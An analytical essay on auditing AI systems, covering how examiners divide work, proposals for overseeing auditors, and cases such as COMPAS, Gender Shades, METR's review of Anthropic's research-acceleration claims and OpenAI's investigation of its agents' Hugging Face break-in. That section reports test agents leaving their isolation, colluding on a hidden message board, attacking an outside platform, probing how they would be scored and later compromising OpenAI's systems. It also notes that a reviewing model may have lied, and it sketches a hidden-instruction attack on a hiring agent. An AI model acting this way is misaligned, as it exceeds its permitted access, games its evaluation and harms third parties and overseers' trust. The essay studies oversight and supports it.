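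Developers work towards a launch date. Several of the ten experts interviewed for *Audit Cards* said that the timing of evaluations can conflict with commercial pressure to release quickly, and some wanted advance guidance on time frames. Other examiners follow different timetables. A consultant is usually brought in when a customer is deciding whether to buy, and a regulator may not get involved until someone complains.

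### Secrets, rivals and incompatible reports

In November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR reported that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

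The concern is legitimate, since a rival could copy what it read. But withholding the material would also leave another evaluator without most of the evidence needed to check METR's reasoning or make the same assessment at another company. The contract did let METR disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which is good practice because the next examiner at least knows what to ask for.

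Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised that the company would not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, was still wary and told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

Consultants' findings circulate even less. Schiff and colleagues found that auditors wrote their final reports almost entirely for readers inside the client's organisation, and did not control whether anyone else saw them. Auditors also compete with one another. Many hoped for more work from the same client, and their own templates and software were part of what they sold, so they had little reason to share them with competitors.

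Even published reports are hard to combine. *Audit Cards* examined 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems, written by developers and outsiders between 2023 and early 2025. Only seven gave any information about the testers' access, computing power or time, and only three about how the testers were chosen or their conflicts of interest. None stated what would make its findings out of date, such as further training of the model. Disclosure varied even within one company, with four Google DeepMind documents averaging between 0.56 and 1.44 on a scale from 0 to 2.

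If two such reports give different rates of harmful answers, a third examiner may be unable to tell whether the model changed or the tests differed. Rules could prevent this by calling for reports to disclose what access and resources the testers had, but only two of the 21 laws, standards and company policies in the same study did so.

### One release, four examiners

Suppose a developer releases a general-purpose model in March. A hiring-software vendor uses it to build an agent that reads applications, emails candidates and books interviews. Four examiners each look at some part of this.

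| Examiner | When | What it examines | What it learns | What it may not share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's internal team | January | The model and the developer's own chatbot | The model obeys 2% of instructions hidden in documents, but a filter on the chatbot stops nearly all of them | Any results, unless management agrees |
| Outside evaluator | February | The model, for three weeks | It can carry out much longer tasks by itself than its predecessor could | Transcripts, and whatever the developer redacts |
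| Employer's consultant | May | The hiring agent | Men and women pass at similar rates, and the agent can read and send the employer's email | The whole memo, which belongs to the employer |
| Data protection regulator | October | The vendor's handling of personal data | The vendor has kept thousands of old applications for too long | Most of what it obtained from the vendor |

Nobody examines what happens when an applicant hides an instruction in a CV, which the agent might obey by emailing other people's applications to a stranger. The developer's filter protects only its own chatbot, not products that customers build on the model. If 50 applicants tried this and each had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 64%.

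All four examiners did competent work. The evaluator did not test hidden instructions because the internal team already had. The consultant assumed that the developer had made the model safe to build on, and the regulator was following up a complaint about old records. The internal team knew about the weakness but did not know that anyone had connected the model to a mailbox full of applications.

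A short note from the internal team would have helped a great deal: "Tested on our chatbot with the filter on, but not in products that can send email." The note contains no trade secrets, though a developer might be reluctant to tell customers what it hasn't tested.

### The case for overlapping examiners

Examiners who coordinate closely are more likely to make the same mistakes, because an evaluator who begins by reading the internal team's results may also adopt the team's assumptions. If each examiner misses 30% of the flaws within their scope and their errors are independent, two examiners with the same scope would both miss only 9%, and three would all miss less than 3%.

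Now suppose, again with invented figures, that a fifth of all serious flaws lie outside that scope, as the hidden CV instruction did. One examiner then misses 44% of all the flaws, two miss 27% and three miss 22%. Adding more examiners with the same scope can never bring the figure below 20%. If the third examiner covered the neglected fifth instead, the three together would miss only about 13%. Overlap between the first two examiners is valuable, but a third would find more flaws by looking outside their scope.

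Examiners with different employers can still make the same errors. Several auditors of Europe's largest platforms withheld opinions on systemic risk because they followed the same industry advice, which another auditor, FTI, ignored. This suggests that variety among examiners matters more than their number. Evaluators who all use the same public test questions, or data that the developer chose, will also tend to overlook the same things.

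Only a few hundred specialists test frontier models, and duplicated work takes up their time. It also takes up the time of the developer's engineers, who have to answer each group's questions. Duplication also lets a company with several reports quote the most favorable one.

As a sensible compromise, examiners could agree beforehand on who covers what, with deliberate overlap on the worst risks. They could then work separately and compare results once each had reached a conclusion. This would keep most of the benefit of independent judgement and show the gaps in time to fill them.

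### Supervising the auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after Enron's collapse. The PCAOB registers accounting firms, sets auditing standards, inspects samples of the firms' work, and can penalise them for poor audits. The AI version would need government approval for its standards and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. A related proposal would give auditors tiered certificates with endorsements for particular specialties, so that a firm good at testing cyber defences couldn't present itself as an expert on biological weapons.

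Such a body could require a common report format. It could also notice that ten audits had all left out the same subject, which no individual auditor could see. But the PCAOB can inspect audits against detailed accounting and auditing rules, and this body would have less to check against. It also wouldn't supervise everyone who matters. In the imagined release, the outside evaluator would probably come under its authority, but the internal team, the consultant and the regulator would not.

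Deborah Raji's 2021 proposal, as Stanford HAI describes it, calls for an audit oversight board that would certify auditors, set standards and oversee audits. Raji designed it mainly for outsiders without a contract, such as campaigners, journalists and academics. A national incident reporting system would help determine what to audit first. Raji thought the Federal Trade Commission could run the scheme because it already had an incident database and a process for vetting outside auditors.

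Incident reports can bring together evidence that no audit would. If one employer found applications leaving its mailbox, the board could warn every other company using the same model. Several US states now require frontier developers to report serious incidents to officials, which could be a start. However, people can report only the harms they notice, and a rejected applicant rarely knows that software misjudged her. Reports might also come too late to prevent a catastrophe if no smaller incident happens first.

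### Audits triggered by events

Brundage and colleagues propose matching the timing of each check to how fast its subject changes. Auditors would periodically examine things that change slowly, such as safety culture, review major changes after a new release or a serious incident, and use automated monitoring for things that can change overnight.

This makes much more sense than a single yearly audit, but it needs more auditors. If every doubling in time horizon triggered a review, the present trend would require one every 3.6 months, and METR already has to skip some releases when running just one kind of test. Somebody therefore has to judge which changes are important enough to review. A developer making this judgement alone would be tempted to call a large change small, much as New York employers could decide for themselves that the hiring law didn't cover them.

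Using releases as the trigger would also miss models that a company uses only internally. It would miss the imagined hiring agent too, because the danger arose when a customer gave an already released model access to email. The agent's vendor would need its own trigger, such as adding a new tool.

Continuous monitoring could quickly detect that a developer had switched off a filter or replaced a model. Experts disagree about how much more it can do. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that auditors must find a way to sample a model's behaviour without the model detecting them. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that sampling doesn't help people anticipate new problems. Both points seem right. Monitoring is a good way to check that known safeguards still work in ordinary use, but it is unlikely to reveal a danger that nobody has thought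 of. It may also involve reading customers' conversations, which raises privacy problems.

### Shared records and mutual recognition

Examiners need records to build on, and Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late unless companies keep them as events happen. Many of the clients that Schiff and colleagues heard about lacked even basic lists of their models, and couldn't trace where their data came from or why someone had made a particular design choice. Auditors spent much of their time encouraging clients to start keeping such records.

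Examiners could share some records with each other without revealing secrets. *Audit Cards* proposes a standard checklist for audit reports, which would state who the auditors were, how the company chose and paid them, what they examined and how, what access they had, and whether anyone reviewed the work. Auditors would also list their assumptions and the limits of their findings, including when the findings would expire. If a register had held these cards for every examination of the model, the employer's consultant could have seen that nobody had tested hidden instructions without the filter.

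This remedy would probably take the least effort, but small auditors can barely spare the time for it, and *Audit Cards* acknowledges that it is hard to verify what auditors disclose. A list of untested weaknesses would also interest attackers, so some entries in the register might have to be visible only to approved examiners.

Examiners in different countries could save more work through mutual recognition, in which one authority accepts an audit done for another. Medical-device regulators in the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and Brazil can already rely on a single audit of a manufacturer's quality system. Illinois has a similar option to accept compliance with a federal law.

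Coordinating audits is harder for AI because governments haven't settled on what kind of examination they want. CDT lists proposals for audits of particular uses, licensed verifiers, a single testing body, government approval before release, and evaluators inside companies. If every authority had to accept the others' conclusions, developers would go to the most lenient one.

Authorities could more easily recognise one another's evidence and draw their own conclusions from it. If an auditor reports how many men and women applied for each job and how many of each passed, a US agency can apply the four-fifths rule, a court can ask whether chance explains the gap, and a European regulator can use whatever measure its law requires. The same could work for tests of frontier models if evaluators recorded the conditions of each test. But much of that evidence would be confidential, and some would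 bear on national security, so governments would have to agree on who could see it before sharing it across borders.

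## When audits have contradicted developers

Sharing evidence helps only if the evidence can show that a developer is wrong. To overturn a developer's claim, an audit needs five things:

- The claim is precise enough to be false. "Our tool is fair" can survive almost any result, whereas "our tool passes the four-fifths rule for every job" cannot.
- The auditor has evidence that the developer didn't select, or can check how the developer selected it.
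- The auditor chooses the method.
- The auditor may publish the conclusion, with enough evidence for others to check it.
- Someone with the power to act on the result is willing to do so, such as a regulator, a court, a customer or the company's own board.

### COMPAS and two meanings of "fair"

COMPAS is software that scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, and some US judges see its scores at sentencing. In May 2016, the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an analysis of the scores given to more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica got the scores from the sheriff's office through a public records request, so the vendor, Northpointe, could not choose which ones the reporters saw. The reporters then checked court records to see who had reoffended within two years.

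| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Of those who did not reoffend, share with a medium or high score | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, share with a low score | 28% | 48% |
| Of those with a medium or high score, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the software was biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been scored as risky. Northpointe replied in July, using ProPublica's published data, that this was the wrong comparison, because a judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely that defendant is to reoffend, and that likelihood was about the same for both races.

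Both sides had done their sums correctly. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that their two measures conflict whenever one group reoffends more often than the other. Suppose a share *p* of a group reoffends, the tool misses a share *m* of those people, and a share *v* of the people it flags go on to reoffend. The tool then correctly flags *p*(1 − *m*) of the group. For every person it flags correctly, it flags (1 − *v*)/*v* wrongly. Dividing the wrongly flagged by the share who don't reoffend, 1 − *p*, gives the false alarm rate:

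*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

If *v* were 60% and *m* were 35% for both races, the different reoffending rates in Broward County would still produce false alarm rates of about 46% for Black defendants and 28% for white ones. A vendor could equalise the false alarms only by making the scores less equal in some other way. (The data also record only the offences that came to the attention of the police, who may watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others.)

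ProPublica chose its own method, had independent evidence and published everything. It still did not overturn Northpointe's position, because nobody with authority had decided what "fair" meant. Northpointe kept selling COMPAS, and in July 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court ruled in *State v. Loomis* that judges could continue using it if they received written warnings about its limits. One warning was that studies had raised questions about how the software classified minority offenders.

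### Gender Shades and the companies it named

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The test used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Each product misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

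Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies.

| Company | In the first audit? | Errors on darker-skinned women, first audit | Errors on darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

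All three companies in the first audit had released new versions within seven months, and all three did better in the second audit than the two companies it added, Amazon and Kairos. This is unusually good, though incomplete, evidence that an audit changed products. Nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos earlier, so they may have improved too, from a worse starting point. The second audit also reused the first one's photographs, so a company could have tuned its software to similar faces without improving it as much for everyone else.

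The retest also checked the companies' claims about their repairs. IBM had announced an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women on a similar set of photographs it had assembled itself. The independent retest found a rate nearly five times as high. Differences in the photographs and settings may explain some of the gap, but a customer who had read only IBM's announcement would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

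Amazon disputed the result, saying that the researchers had tested an old version of its product and that guessing someone's gender is a different task from matching a face to a known person, the use that worried people most. The second objection has some merit, since a high error rate on one task doesn't establish the rate on another, but it doesn't excuse the errors the researchers found.

Unlike the COMPAS dispute, this one involved no serious disagreement about the criterion, because software that labels a woman as a man has clearly made a mistake.

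### Anthropic's August report

The 2026 cases concern "automated R&D", the possibility that AI will speed up the development of more powerful AI and leave people less time to notice dangers. This is harder to assess than whether a label is right. Anthropic covers it in one section of its risk reports, several of which METR has reviewed.

The first reviews mostly assessed whether Anthropic had made its case. In March, METR (2026) published reviews of two versions of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. METR had seen unredacted text and expected Anthropic to update the public version to resemble the later version. In May, METR (2026) was more critical, judging that the automated R&D section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models, which METR thought was weak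 evidence because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI would greatly speed up research before it could take over the research completely.

METR's second review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, took into account changes that Anthropic planned. The review used non-public evidence, but METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to keep that evidence private. Finding that a conclusion lacks support is also a milder criticism than finding it false.

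Anthropic's next report, in August, contained a claim that could be false. According to the public version, AI had sped up the company's research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), an article for investors, repeated that the company did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast.

METR had the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

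The public sentence was literally consistent with the estimate behind it but still gave readers the wrong idea. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

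Anthropic had chosen the subject by writing the report, and it could redact non-public information from METR's review, though METR could tell readers that it had done so. Another METR team, which reviewed a different section of the same report, had worse terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic redacted nothing from that review, and its comments led to minor changes but did not alter any conclusions. That team had worked only from Anthropic's internal report.

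An outsider found the difference between "less than two" and "roughly two" by reading both versions of one document. Every developer that publishes a redacted risk report could allow this, and it is easier to provide than most of the access that auditors ask for.

### Eleven weeks of internal data

METR also made its own estimate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about 15 interviews with staff and studied internal benchmark scores, computing use and headcount. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the analysis.

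METR controlled its own methods and conclusions. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but according to Brinsa, METR got more access than it expected. The evaluators neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased models, so the assessment relies on Anthropic's records and its employees' accounts.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. The main public evidence is that an index combining many benchmark scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was only 1.4. One explanation it considered was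 that the index had understated how capable Anthropic's earlier models were, which would exaggerate the later rise.

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, internal data on unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. These data make it hard to maintain that Anthropic had made one jump and then returned to its old pace, an argument he points out someone could make by looking only at public models.

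METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. This doesn't settle whether Anthropic's August sentence was false, because the two "factors of two" have different baselines. Anthropic compared its research with what it would have been without AI, while METR compared the recent pace of progress with an earlier one. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without that extra help would have been 1.2, so AI would have multiplied it by about 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2). The true factor would be higher because AI was already helping somewhat in the earlier period, but nobody has published how much. The case against the August sentence therefore depends mainly on Anthropic's private estimate.

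Readers can't check much of the rest because Anthropic redacted so much of the key evidence. They have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", in the assessment's words, quoted by Brinsa. The redacted material includes the analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz. That analysis bears on whether the acceleration will continue. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an outsider who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

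Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, did not contest the findings and wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the assessment as showing that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. The summary omitted the restriction to well-specified tasks and the wide range.

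#### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains that Anthropic meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and read only the public version. Based on that version, she thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

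In a securities filing earlier that week, Anthropic had said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Anthropic thus moved from "not yet" to "met" in about three months, without conceding that its August models had met the threshold.

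The dates don't show whether METR deserves the credit. Anthropic had the underlying data all along and newer models to measure. It must also have read METR's draft before 5 November to redact it, so even the first filing may reflect METR's work. A company that misleads investors in a securities filing can also be sued, so it has good reason to be careful whether or not an evaluator is watching.

### Six days at OpenAI

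In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then invited two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the arrangement in unusual detail.

The parties agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had published the day before the agreement, such as what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI also set the period to be examined. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives it as 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say it began on 26 June, but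 almost all the records they read were from 7 July or later.

They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a board they were not supposed to have. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' activity seemed aimed mainly at finding out how OpenAI would score their work, not at stealing the answers.

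OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts of individual agents, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These could show how the attackers behaved but not what share of the agents took part. The investigators noted the limits of the data in drafts of their report. OpenAI twice invited them back, extended the work from two days to six, and provided 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and checked whether their records included the agents that had sent them. They concluded that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

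This was a good way to test evidence that a developer had selected. They still had much less than METR thinks a thorough investigation needs, as described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

| What a thorough investigation needs | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model that made up about 95% of the attackers |
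| Complete transcripts, or the means to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, some with small parts missing |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | None, because the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |

The investigators also couldn't read everything themselves, since many of the transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments. They relied on copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis, and other copies of that model were among the attackers. Wijk and colleagues report that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and that they could not rule out that it had lied to them. They saw no sign of lying and couldn't have done the work in six days without the model, but an auditor would ideally check the results with another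 company's model.

OpenAI withheld various quantities and some details of how it had trained and used the research model, and it limited the investigators to 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning. It also commented on emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some edits in response. They write that they knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgement calls, but they stand by their conclusions.

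The larger limitation was the scope. The investigators did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, the quality of its own investigation, its planned repairs, or the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. They did not see OpenAI's 37-page report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their job, so they had little opportunity to contradict OpenAI's account of the incident.

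A reader commenting under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong criticised OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The comment said the arrangement fell short of the access given to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air crashes. That level of access is a fair goal, but the NTSB has legal powers, and the alternative in July was probably no outside investigation. The six-day investigation produced a detailed public account of what the agents did, which OpenAI used in part for its own report.

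No fix can be traced to the earlier audits, but a later piece of work may have led to one. According to METR's *Updates*, one METR employee and one from Redwood spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, and found several new weaknesses. When they began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. By late October, OpenAI reported in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it was monitoring every such run for its most capable models.

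### Which condition was missing

The table applies the five conditions to the main cases.

| Case | Claim that could be false | Evidence the developer did not select | Auditor's own method | Right to publish | Someone acted on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | No agreed meaning of "fair" | Yes | Yes | Yes | A court required warnings |
| Gender Shades, companies in the first audit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The companies |
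| Amazon in the second audit | Yes, for guessing gender | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not at first |
| Anthropic's August report | Yes, narrowly | No, but it included the private version | Yes | Yes, without most of the key evidence | Anthropic, for uncertain reasons |
| Hugging Face break-in | None to test | Partly, after requests for more | Within seven agreed questions | Yes, with redactions | Unclear |

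METR saw far more than ProPublica or the Gender Shades researchers did, but could publish less of it. Nobody could have discovered from outside that Anthropic's private estimate was so close to two.

METR's main weakness is that it has little power to act on its findings. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because it has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and is not independent, citing METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. He wrote this in September, and METR's November findings show that it can embarrass Anthropic despite those ties. But he is right about authority, since METR could only have complained if Anthropic had ignored the findings. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should subpoena the full assessment from Anthropic, which would give the evidence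 to people who can make laws.

Authority doesn't help much if the person who holds it has no clear question to decide. Wisconsin's judges had ample authority over how courts used COMPAS, but no agreed measure of fairness to apply. X's auditor, by contrast, reached a clear finding on systemic risk under EU law, but X rejected it when the Commission had not yet decided.

### Audits, publicity and the cost of giving way

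Developers sometimes respond to bad publicity, the law or their customers more than to audits. Hugging Face, its users and the press knew about the break-in before OpenAI let anyone investigate. Political pressure explains Amazon's and IBM's decisions on face recognition better than the error rates found by auditors. Amazon stopped selling face recognition to the police in June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd and about 17 months after the audit that criticised it. IBM left the general face-recognition business the same week, although it had cut its error rates by then.

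But publicity is only part of the explanation. *Machine Bias* was at least as famous as *Gender Shades*, and Northpointe did not back down. All the face-recognition companies could read that such products worked badly for darker-skinned women, yet in August 2018 the three with the lowest error rates were those whose own figures had been published. An audit seems to make publicity harder to dismiss by attaching a number to a particular product. The two explanations overlap in that the companies may well have given in to publicity that would not have existed without the audit.

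What a developer would lose by giving way probably matters as much as either. Microsoft could retrain its software on more varied faces and end up with a better product. Northpointe could not have equalised false alarms without making its scores worse by the measure it had defended. Anthropic could change a sentence in a filing, and OpenAI could extend its monitoring to more of its training. None of the 2026 audits is known to have made a developer withdraw a model or give up something it badly wanted to do.

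The best evidence that an audit works by itself would be a developer fixing a fault that only the auditor had found, before the public heard about it. Anthropic's planned revisions after METR criticised its February report come fairly close, although the company knew that METR would publish, and it planned to revise a document, not a model. Retests would help to show whether an audit led to a change. Raji and Buolamwini retested face-recognition products with the same photographs and added companies that the first audit had not tested, so they could show which products had improved. METR could similarly retest OpenAI's monitoring system in a year to see whether OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses METR reported, and whether it had also fixed any that METR had not pointed out.
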